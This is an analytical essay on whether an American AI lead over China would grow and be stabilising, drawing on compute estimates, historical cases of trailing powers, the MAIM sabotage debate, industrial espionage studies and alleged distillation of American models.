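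Rhodium Group estimates that China could make enough processors for between 1.2 million and more than 6 million Huawei AI chips in 2027, depending on how many are defective and how much factory capacity goes to them. Each finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory. Two South Korean companies and one American company control the market for it, and the United States bans sales to China. Huawei's chips are also much slower than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (a measure of calculations per second) when running models, and Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50. At those speeds, 6 million Huawei chips would provide as much computing power as 240,000 Rubin R200s.

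So far, though, more compute has not produced a steadily larger lead in models. American spending on data centres rose from five times China's in 2022 and 2023 to ten times in 2025, yet Rhodium Group finds that Chinese developers narrowed the gap in ability. Anthropic says they did this by getting around American rules through smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. If that is right, closing these routes should widen the gap.

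Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required overseas data centres to have a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai's next flagship model has missed its November release and may not appear until 2027. One source blames the delay partly on better American defences against distillation. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

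VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, who thinks that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, which would make them more exposed to the curbs. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Some Chinese companies may keep their access to overseas computing, however, because the US Commerce Department will consider licence requests case by case.

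### Would the lead grow on its own?

The lead will grow only if Chinese developers advance more slowly than American ones. Suppose China is six months behind at the end of 2026. If a month of Chinese work achieves what took American developers three quarters of a month, the lag grows by a quarter of a month every month and reaches 12 months at the end of 2028. By that date, the lag would reach 18 months if China advanced at half the American speed, and 24 months only if it advanced at a quarter.

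Chinese progress would therefore have to slow only moderately to produce Anthropic's lower figure, but drastically to produce its upper one. Moonshot's expected delays would halve its rate of progress if each new model were no bigger an improvement than before, but a company that releases models less often may improve them more each time.

Anthropic expects the gap to widen, and Chinese executives describe part of how that would happen. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gaps in talent, models and applications all came from its shortage of compute. Rhodium Group explains that a laboratory with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and gives its researchers fewer chances to learn, so the best people go elsewhere. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions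 in 2019, which found that 87 still did in 2025.

The other part of the mechanism is AI that helps build its successors. Rhodium Group reports that leading developers have begun to use their models this way, but the results do not yet show a growing lead. AISI found that the lag in cyber skills shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag between open and closed models rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, too small a change to count as compounding. The frontier on Epoch AI's index has also risen in a straight line since September 2024, whereas a strong feedback loop should have made it curve upwards. This is weak evidence, because equal steps on the index may not represent equal gains in ability.

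A lead can compound only if the leader keeps most of the benefit. American companies sell access to many of their best models, and Anthropic complains that Chinese developers use them to speed up their own research. Techniques also spread when companies publish them or employees change jobs. These leaks may have hidden an existing feedback loop. Past lags would also be a poor guide to future ones if AI systems took over most research and American companies kept the best systems to themselves.

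### Who leads in the rest of the AI economy?

Wohlforth's theory requires a lead in every element of power. Rhodium Group's comparison suggests that democracies don't lead in every part of even the AI economy. Rhodium divides it into eight layers and compares China with a bloc it calls the "G7+", which consists of the G7 countries, the whole EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

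| Layer | Rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials |
| Energy | China leads | By 2030 it could power more than twice the data centre capacity that the US could |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | Three G7+ companies control the market for high-bandwidth memory |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | Chinese providers have almost no share of AI cloud markets abroad |
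| AI models | Parity | US models are more capable, but Chinese ones had 41% of downloads on the Hugging Face platform in 2025, against 31% for US ones |
| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | Huawei and ZTE have about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 |
| Connected devices | China dominant | China had 47% of smartphone exports in 2023 |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | The US has 37 online software companies with revenue above $1 billion, and China has none |

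The ratings are based mostly on market shares, which can understate the damage from losing one material. For example, China produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium, which is used in the fibre-optic cables that data centres need in large quantities. It restricted germanium exports in 2023 in response to American chip controls. New rare earth mines outside China take about eight years to open on average, so China will keep much of this leverage beyond 2028.

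The bloc's strength also depends on cooperation. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but relies on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and equipment from Europe and Japan. Rhodium Group thinks China is the only country with a credible path to making nearly everything itself.

Qian thinks Americans often overestimate China's other strengths, such as abundant electricity, which cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Rhodium Group partly agrees. It calculates that China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware by 2030, but that less efficient Chinese chips would reduce this to the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts. The chip shortage also limits AI adoption, because AI agents need computing power whenever they run. China's government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent of the economy by 2027, a target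 Rhodium Group considers vague.

Qian and Rhodium Group answer different questions. Qian asks whether China would overtake the United States in frontier models if American companies slowed down, and thinks most of China's other advantages matter little to that question. Rhodium Group asks who will supply and benefit from AI over the next decade, which makes factories and minerals much more important. On a visit to Washington, Qian found that nobody could say how large a lead would be enough.

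### Would a lead in models win wars?

A common measure of AI ability is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Suppose this length doubles every four months and the leader's best model can handle 16-hour tasks.

| Lead | Ratio of task lengths | Longest task for the trailing side |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 8 hours |
| 12 months | 8 | 2 hours |
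| 24 months | 64 | 15 minutes |
| 36 months | 512 | About 2 minutes |

The last row shows the three-year gap that Amodei compared to medieval swordsmen facing Marines. But a model that can complete tasks 512 times as long does not give its owner 512 times as many missiles or make each one 512 times as effective, and the longer tasks may not be more useful to an army.

Manufacturing also limits the advantage. Suppose design and planning take half the time needed to field a new weapon, and production, testing and training take the other half. If AI made design and planning 64 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be only about twice as fast. Making design and planning eight times as fast would already make the process 1.8 times as fast, so the extra AI lead would add little speed. Amodei expects AI to speed up production as well, which would weaken this objection.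 But production needs machines and materials, the areas where Rhodium Group finds China strongest.

A large advantage in weapons does not always decide a battle or a war. At Isandlwana in January 1879, a Zulu army that fought mostly with spears destroyed a British force with modern rifles. Britain still won the war within six months, partly because it could send more men and guns. In Afghanistan, the Taliban outlasted a far better-equipped American army over twenty years. The outcome of a limited war also depends on how much each side cares about the stakes, how far its forces have to travel and how long its supplies last. In a war over Taiwan, China would be fighting close to home for something its leaders value highly.

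Amodei's comparison would fit better if AI gave one side a capability its rival could neither survive nor work around, such as the ability to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Current leads of four to eight months are not evidence of such a capability. They are also much shorter than the three years in his comparison, and a military needs time to turn a better model into better equipment.

Hacking is the main exception, because the weapon is software. Anthropic expects that governments could deploy new AI hacking abilities within weeks. Its Mythos model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company 360, described the result as "one-way transparency", in which the United States could see China's weaknesses but China could not see America's. This advantage lasts only until defenders fix the flaws or Chinese models can find them too. The Chinese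 model Kimi K3 has already completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, although that network had no active defenders.

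## Was preponderance ever stabilizing for the trailing side?

A state that is far weaker than its rival may keep the peace because it is deterred, meaning that it would like to change the settlement but expects to lose a war. It may also keep the peace because it accepts the settlement and has no grievance worth fighting over, even if it could win. These two reasons are hard to tell apart while the gap is wide. The weaker state is insecure if it fears what the leader might do, and so arms and waits. It can be both deterred and insecure, since a government that is afraid to fight today has reason to prepare for later.

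| Condition | While the gap is wide | As the gap narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | No attack | More challenges to the leader |
| Acceptance | Little arming against the leader | Little change |
| Insecurity | Arming, especially against the leader's weak points | Arming continues until the state feels safe |

China and Russia provide a test, because both were far behind the United States in the 1990s and both later recovered some ground.

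### China after the Gulf War

In early 1991, American-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait after six weeks of air attacks and four days of fighting on the ground. Iraq's army, like China's, relied heavily on old Soviet designs. In January 1993, China's military leaders adopted a new strategy for fighting local wars with high technology. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel argues in *Active Defense* (2019) that they did so mainly in response to a new way of fighting, and that they could because the Communist Party was by then united enough.

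Rush Doshi gives more weight to fear of the United States. In *The Long Game* (2021), he argues that the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse persuaded Chinese leaders that the United States was now their main threat. They kept a low profile because they were weak, and invested in mines, missiles and submarines that could keep American forces at a distance. If Fravel is right, China would probably have modernized its forces in a multipolar world too, whereas in Doshi's account American preponderance was a large part of the cause.

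A crisis over Taiwan soon showed how far China would go. In June 1995 the United States let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit Cornell, his old university. China tested missiles near the island that summer and again in March 1996, this time close to Taiwan's two main ports and shortly before a presidential election. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, China ended its exercises without attacking, and Lee won the election.

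Although this looks like successful deterrence, China may not have planned an attack. In *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (2000), the political scientist Robert Ross interprets the exercises as coercion rather than preparation for an invasion. China wanted Washington to stop encouraging Taiwanese independence, and in his view it largely succeeded. The carriers also did not lead China to accept American naval power. China bought Russian destroyers armed with missiles designed to sink large warships, and later developed a ballistic missile that could hit a carrier.

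In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had misidentified the building, but Beijing did not accept that explanation. Fiona Cunningham argues in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) that the bombing and the Taiwan crisis convinced Chinese leaders that they had too little leverage over the United States in a limited war. They did not want to threaten to use nuclear weapons first and could not soon match American conventional forces, so they turned to precise conventional missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons.

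The bombing also started a debate in Beijing about whether the world was still safe enough for China to put economic growth first. Chinese leaders decided that it was, and in 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization. Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Is China a Status Quo Power?* (2003), found that China was taking part in more international institutions than before and was not balancing against the United States as hard as it could have. China seems to have accepted much of the US-led economic order while arming against American military dominance, especially around Taiwan.

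### Russia and NATO

Russia could not afford a military build-up in the 1990s. It objected to NATO's plans to expand, but in May 1997 it signed an agreement with the alliance on consultation. NATO invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join that July, and they became members in March 1999, twelve days before the alliance began bombing Yugoslavia.

That June, about 200 Russian soldiers occupied the airport at Pristina, in Kosovo, before NATO troops could reach it. Moscow wanted to fly in reinforcements, but Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria refused to let its aircraft through. Russia settled for a part in the peacekeeping force. In 2000 it adopted a military doctrine that widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons, a cheap way to make up for weak conventional forces. Russia was deterred and showed restraint, but it remained insecure and showed little sign of accepting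 its weaker position.

Scholars disagree about whether NATO's enlargement caused the later conflict with Russia. In *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault* (2014), John Mearsheimer blamed enlargement for the war in Ukraine. He argued that any great power would resist a rival alliance on its border, and that Russia did so after NATO declared in 2008 that Ukraine and Georgia would become members. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, replied that Russian leaders cooperated with the United States for several years after that declaration, and that Vladimir Putin turned hostile because of protests at home and a revolution in Kyiv. Kimberly Marten, in *Reconsidering NATO Expansion* (2018), thinks relations would probably have worsened even without enlargement, because Russia had lost status and its domestic politics favoured nationalists.

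Russia's behaviour when Finland joined NATO in 2023 counts against the idea that it simply feared invasion. NATO's land border with Russia roughly doubled in length, yet Russia had moved many of its troops from that region to fight in Ukraine. But a government can feel insecure about its influence or its own survival without expecting NATO to invade. Mearsheimer and McFaul both describe insecurity in this broader sense, but they disagree about whether the threat was the alliance or the example of a democracy next door.

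### Two cautious decades

Brooks and Wohlforth think American power kept Russia and China cautious, and the timing supports them. Neither country fought a war against another state between 1991 and August 2008, when Russia invaded Georgia. China took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012 and soon began building artificial islands in the South China Sea. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. At the exchange rates of the time, Russia's economy was about a fiftieth the size of America's in 1999 and about a ninth in 2008. Both governments took more risks as they grew stronger, which we would expect if American power had deterred them but not if they had accepted it.

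The timing is not proof, because other things also changed. China was getting rich through trade and had much to lose from a war. Russia was fighting in Chechnya and was nearly bankrupt. The overall balance of power also makes Russia's later choice of targets hard to explain. Russia was still far behind, with an economy a ninth the size of America's, and it attacked Georgia and Ukraine, which the United States had not promised to defend, rather than the Baltic states, which it had. American commitments in particular places may therefore have mattered more than the size of the lead.

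Thomas Christensen warned in *Posing Problems without Catching Up* (2001) that China might fight over Taiwan while it was still much weaker, if its leaders believed they could inflict enough casualties to make the United States give up. The American lead probably did make both countries more careful, but the effect depended on what they expected Washington to do in each dispute.

### China's nuclear build-up

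China expanded its nuclear arsenal after the conventional gap had narrowed, not in the 1990s, when it was furthest behind, so being behind does not by itself explain the buildup. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024, and expected more than 1,000 by 2030.

Henrik Hiim, Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan, in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), attribute the change mainly to Chinese fears about American weapons. Chinese strategists worried that precise conventional missiles could destroy part of their arsenal and that missile defences could stop much of the rest. They also thought the United States had become more willing to use a small nuclear weapon if it was losing a conventional war. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), sees a less specific motive.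 He thinks Chinese leaders believe a larger arsenal will make the West respect China and accept its rise.

If Hiim and his colleagues are right, American AI that could find submarines and mobile missiles would prompt China to build more of both, and credible limits on such uses would help restrain the buildup. If Zhao is right, China wants recognition as much as protection, so it may keep building regardless of what the United States does.

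### How China describes the plans for an AI lead

Bauschard asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Amodei's September 2026 essay drew a quick response, partly because it was so direct. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that his proposed measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

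The Foreign Ministry answered in general terms. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he added the next day that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should play the main role.

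A blunter Chinese commentary from the state-run Global Times, reposted as 北京日报's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) (Beijing Daily's "Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"), accuses Amodei of wanting to choke off China's technology first, pull further ahead, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown on conditions. That is a hostile but recognizable summary of the sequence he proposes. The commentary also lists protecting model weights from theft as a containment measure, alongside the chip ban and the crackdown on distillation, though an American reader would probably regard a company protecting its own weights as purely defensive.

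Hu Dingkun had made a similar complaint in July in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. His commentary, *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* ("Who is the real 'supervillain' of global AI?") (胡, 2026), argues that Washington restricts access to its best models to create a technology gap and keep first use for itself. It also cites press reports that the US National Security Agency used Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks, and that American forces used a model from Elon Musk's xAI in an operation that struck 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Reports like these make it harder for a reader in Beijing to believe that a democratic lead is defensive.

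China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, treated the essay more as business strategy. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes its editorial, which says the American companies want to blunt China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The editorial also calls for the two countries to "cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone". The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* also quotes the editorial as saying that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

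The scholars and analysts these outlets quote mostly agree with them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese models. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, who thinks Americans fear that others would treat them the way Americans would treat others. Zhou describes one half of a security dilemma but does not consider whether Chinese leaders make the same assumption.

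State media quote people who support the official position, so the agreement among those quoted is weak evidence of what Chinese experts believe. The government also wants the chips, so it would have reason to complain about "hegemony" even if it were not afraid. A statement by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, may be more revealing, because China's internet regulator published it and he was arguing for tighter controls at home. According to Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026), Chen called AI a new path of great-power rivalry and asked for closer supervision of data, computing infrastructure, and civilian and military uses. Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing fears that falling behind would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's return as a global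 power.

Both suggest insecurity but not panic. Qi's article cites a finding that the best Chinese models were only 2.7 percent behind the best American ones, and most of the commentary treats the American plans as a sign of anxiety about being overtaken. None of these statements includes a threat to attack an American data centre. A government that believed its rival was a year from overwhelming power might speak differently or say nothing.

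### Would a trailing state sabotage the leader's AI?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that a state in that position would try to stop a rival that was about to build AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. If the rival kept control of the system, it could overpower other states, and if it lost control, they might all suffer. As in other commitment problems, either outcome gives the threatened state a reason to act first, and a data centre is an easier target than an army.

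The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It describes a series of steps that a threatened state could take:

1. Spy on the rival's AI projects.
2. Sabotage them covertly, for example by having an insider damage a training run.
3. Attack data centres or their power supplies openly with cyberweapons.
4. Bomb the data centres.

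The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position. If each side knows that a bid for dominance will provoke sabotage, neither should make one. The paper advises governments to make the threat of sabotage clear, keep data centres away from cities, and find ways to check on each other's projects. On this view, an American attempt at a monopoly would be more likely to bring attacks than peace.

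The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to strike before its rival has done anything violent. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that the threat would be clear or reliable enough to deter. The threshold for a strike is particularly hard to set. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most worried about AI that improves itself with little human involvement, but companies already use their models to help build new ones. No single day will mark the change from such help to full automation, and an outsider may not be able to tell how far along a company is.

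The difficulty of attributing sabotage causes problems for both the victim and the attacker. A training run can fail because of faulty chips or bad code, so a victim may not notice sabotage, or may blame a rival for an accident. An attacker that stays hidden avoids retaliation but doesn't show that it will enforce its threat, and claiming responsibility would mean admitting that it attacked a stronger country.

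The effect of sabotage is also doubtful, because a company can keep copies of its weights and move work to another site. To illustrate, if each successful attack delayed the leader by three months, a trailing state six months behind would need two to draw level. At 24 months behind, the upper end of Anthropic's target, it would need eight, and the leader would improve its defences after each one. A larger lead may give the trailing side a stronger motive for sabotage but less hope that sabotage will be enough. It might then give up or move to more destructive attacks.

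Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to such criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear thresholds and that governments can clarify them by discussing them in advance. A state can also repeat an attack or choose a stronger one, and very large data centres are hard to hide or protect. Governments did leave many Cold War red lines vague, but a vague line is more dangerous when the threatened response is a first strike, because the leading state could cross it unknowingly and then regard the attack as unprovoked.

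*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (RAND, 2025), by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, argues that leaders would have to hold several beliefs at once to choose a preventive attack. They would have to expect the rival's AI to cause a very large and harmful shift in power, think that an attack would delay it substantially, and consider the consequences of attacking tolerable. They would also have to think that alternatives, such as catching up or relying on nuclear deterrence, were worse. This makes an attack unlikely in most circumstances, though leaders could hold all these beliefs in a crisis even if the beliefs were wrong.

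History also gives reason to doubt that preventive attacks are common or effective. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but did not. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that Saddam Hussein responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme. In both cases the potential attacker was the stronger side, whereas China would be attacking a country that was ahead of it and could retaliate. The Soviet Union, which was also behind, responded to the American atomic monopoly by building its own bomb, and copying the leader's work is usually safer than trying to destroy it.

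### What would acceptance look like?

In 1995 Japan's economy was a little over 70 percent the size of America's at current exchange rates. Japan quarrelled bitterly with Washington over trade, and it had the money and skill to build nuclear weapons and a much larger navy. It built neither, and it kept American bases on its territory. Japan had strong reasons of its own for this, including its memory of the Second World War and fear of its neighbours, but what matters here is that its behaviour towards the United States changed little as its power grew.

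An equivalent sign from China would have to be something that a deterred or frightened state would avoid. China might let its banks or hospitals depend on American models that Washington could switch off. It might pass up a chance to catch up, for example by delaying a frontier training run that it had the chips to complete. Developing fewer weapons to use against American carriers and satellites would also count, if China kept this up as it grew stronger.

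Agreement on shared dangers would be weaker evidence. The Straits Times reports that on 14 September, the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body warned that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", the danger Amodei had emphasized. An essay on a Fudan University website says the two countries can discuss cyberattacks, loss of control and limits on AI in nuclear command, as long as guardrails do not become new technology barriers. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, suggests developing ways to verify safety before the two sides trust each other. China could do all of this without accepting an American lead, just as Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles.

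China has also begun to organize other countries around its own approach. In July 2026 it signed an agreement in Shanghai with representatives of 29 countries to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), China will also offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. These arrangements are far from a military alliance, but they give governments an alternative to joining an American-led coalition.

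American policy makes it harder to tell whether China accepts the American lead. Hu notes that American developers closely restrict Chinese users, and the shutdown of two leading models in June 2026 showed that Washington can cut off access altogether. China cannot depend on models and chips that the United States will not sell it, so it would pursue self-reliance in much the same way whether it resented the American lead or was merely adapting to being shut out.

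## Why would a trailing power steal technology rather than build it?

Wohlforth expected weaker states to put up with American dominance because balancing against it would cost too much. He was thinking mainly of armies, fleets and alliances. But research is also a large part of the cost of internal balancing, and a state can avoid some of that cost by copying the leader's discoveries.

Suppose there are ten plausible ways to build a new system, each costs $1 billion to try, and only one works. A leader that has to try all ten spends $10 billion. A trailing power that steals the answer can repeat the one that worked for $1 billion. Even if it spends another $1 billion on spying and preparing its engineers, its total is a fifth of the leader's. AI development has a similar cost structure. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that most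 of this went to experiments rather than the final training of the models it released.

Theft is also less likely to provoke the leader than other kinds of balancing. The leader can see an arms build-up, and an alliance needs partners who may refuse to join. But the leader may not notice spying, or may be unable to prove who was responsible. Great powers all spy on one another, so they rarely treat spying as a reason for war. Theft would therefore suit the economic prebalancing that Layne described.

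Stealing technology probably provokes a much milder response than an open bid for military parity would. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) compiles 164 publicly known incidents of espionage against American companies, 80 percent of which benefited China, and finds that the companies hardly reacted. They kept patenting with foreign inventors, hiring Chinese science and engineering graduates, and doing business in China. The US government reacted more strongly, with prosecutions. The Justice Department started a "China Initiative" in 2018 and had brought more than 70 cases by 2021, but it ended the program in 2022 after critics accused it of profiling scientists of Chinese descent.

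China is far from the first trailing power to steal technology. Kao and Tadepalli note that George Washington and Alexander Hamilton backed a programme to obtain the secrets of Britain's textile industry.

### What spying did for East Germany

Some of the best evidence on what a state gains from theft comes from East Germany. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had informants in West German companies and universities, and a database of what they sent home survived the fall of the regime. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used these records to study the period from 1970 to 1989. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), they traced 151,627 pieces of information to 16 economic sectors. They then compared the flow of information in each sector with later changes in the gap between the two countries' total factor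 productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

A simple comparison could mislead because spies have more to steal in sectors where the other side is inventing quickly, and the gap would tend to widen in those sectors anyway. An earlier version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes two checks for this. One used only informants already in place in 1970, before the Stasi could adjust its network to later events. The other looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, for instance because they had retired or feared arrest. Both checks produced somewhat larger effects than the main method. Stasi information also had no clear relationship with the productivity of other Western countries, which did not receive it.

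The published study estimates that without East German spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year, while the operating budget of the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm was only tens of millions of marks. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the study's 2017 version estimated a drop of only about 6 percent without the spying.

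Even so, spying did not bring East Germany close to parity. West German productivity was still almost three times East Germany's in 1989. In computers and electronics, the sector that the Stasi targeted most, the gap still grew. The 2017 version estimates that West Germany's productivity in this sector was about 5.2 times East Germany's by 1989, and would have been about 6.6 times as high without the spying.

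Most of the benefit came from relatively few items. Stasi officers rated only 2.8 percent of the assessed information as "very valuable", and this group had by far the largest effect per item. The gains were greatest in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West, probably because its engineers could use what they received. Chinese AI developers are also close behind the leaders. A few important secrets could therefore help them more than a mass of stolen files.

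China would still have reason to want American developers' methods even if it could buy more American chips. East Germany did rely more heavily on spying as Western governments tightened their embargo on advanced goods, which might suggest that relaxing chip controls would reduce China's incentive to steal. But Glitz and Meyersson found that spying was about as useful in sectors with relatively free imports as in those without.

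Spying also seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Patents are an imperfect measure, because a company cannot easily patent an invention it has copied. But the pattern matches the historian Kristie Macrakis's account of a state that put more and more resources into stealing technology while its own innovation suffered. A country that neglects its own research may keep up with the leader but will struggle to overtake it.

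East German spying had no measurable effect on West German productivity, which is unsurprising because companies in the two countries sold mostly in separate markets. American and Chinese companies often compete directly. Kao and Tadepalli find that revenue and research spending at American companies fall by about 40 percent within five years of a successful theft, but do not fall after a failed attempt. Theft can narrow a gap by weakening the leader as well as by helping the thief. The losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology stays valuable for longer, so theft may do less damage in AI. The study covers only incidents that became public, and it found no evidence that Chinese exporters gained world market share from the thefts.

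### Why stolen plans did not give China an F-22

Gilpin assumed that a leader's military techniques would spread to its rivals. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli think this was true of battleships before the First World War but is no longer true of the most advanced weapons. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) compares two attempts to copy a leader. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, in 1906, and Germany was building ships of the same quality within a few years.

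China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter, took much longer. By the Gillis' account, Chinese hackers obtained about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs for stealth aircraft. An American court confirmed part of this wider effort in 2016, when Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal data on American military aircraft. China also acquired the wreck of an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. Yet its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service only in 2017, about two decades after work on it began, which is roughly as long as the F-22 had taken. The Gillis judged the J-20 to be easier to detect and to have weaker engines. They cite an estimated price of $100 million to $120 million, only 16 to 30 percent less than the F-22's $143 million.

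The Gillis see two obstacles to using stolen technology. The first is a lack of "absorptive capacity", the laboratories, test sites and skilled workers needed to use stolen information. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but the Soviet Union could not reproduce them until companies in Japan and Norway broke Western export rules to supply more precise machine tools. The second obstacle is tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire through practice and often cannot write down. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019), the Gillis describe how the US Navy needed more than a decade and $69 million to recreate a material for nuclear warheads that Americans had first made in the 1980s, because the people who knew how to make it had left. The same article argues that stolen data help most when a country is "almost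 there" and lacks only a few pieces, which matches the East German evidence.

Some of the Gillis' evidence is now out of date, because China has since built the J-20 in large numbers and equipped it with Chinese engines. But the Gillis argued only that copying would save China less time and money than most people assumed, not that China would fail.

How far their argument applies to AI depends on what the thief takes. Someone who steals the plans for a fighter still has to build it, but a file of weights is a finished model, and a copy works as well as the original. Tacit knowledge protects the process of making models much better than it protects the models themselves. A developer's staff know which data to use, which warning signs to look for during training and which promising ideas have already failed, and much of this may never be written down. A model made by distillation is more like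 the J-20, in that it can resemble the original without performing as well.

### Copying a model through its answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of the same practice that month. Google has described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts without naming anyone.

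The White House took up the accusation on 23 April in a memorandum, NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he acknowledged that the copies do not reproduce the full abilities of the originals. ASIS International reports his concern that the copies can appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and that whoever makes them can remove the original's safeguards.

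These are still allegations. The companies making them can see the accounts and the traffic, so they are well placed to know, but they also compete with the companies they accuse. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) points out that the public debate has relied on what the targeted companies chose to disclose, and that the record does not show how important distillation is to any particular Chinese developer.

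*Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation matters a great deal. It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the exchanges with Claude contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens in a stage of R1's training in which the model learned to imitate good solutions. CNAS concludes that even a third of the extracted total would be orders of magnitude larger.

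A third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times as large as DeepSeek's dataset, but the three companies did not take equal shares. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek collected between 1.4 billion and 3.6 billion tokens, less than it had used for R1. Distillation could have helped MiniMax substantially, but it explains little of DeepSeek's progress unless DeepSeek did much more of it than Anthropic detected.

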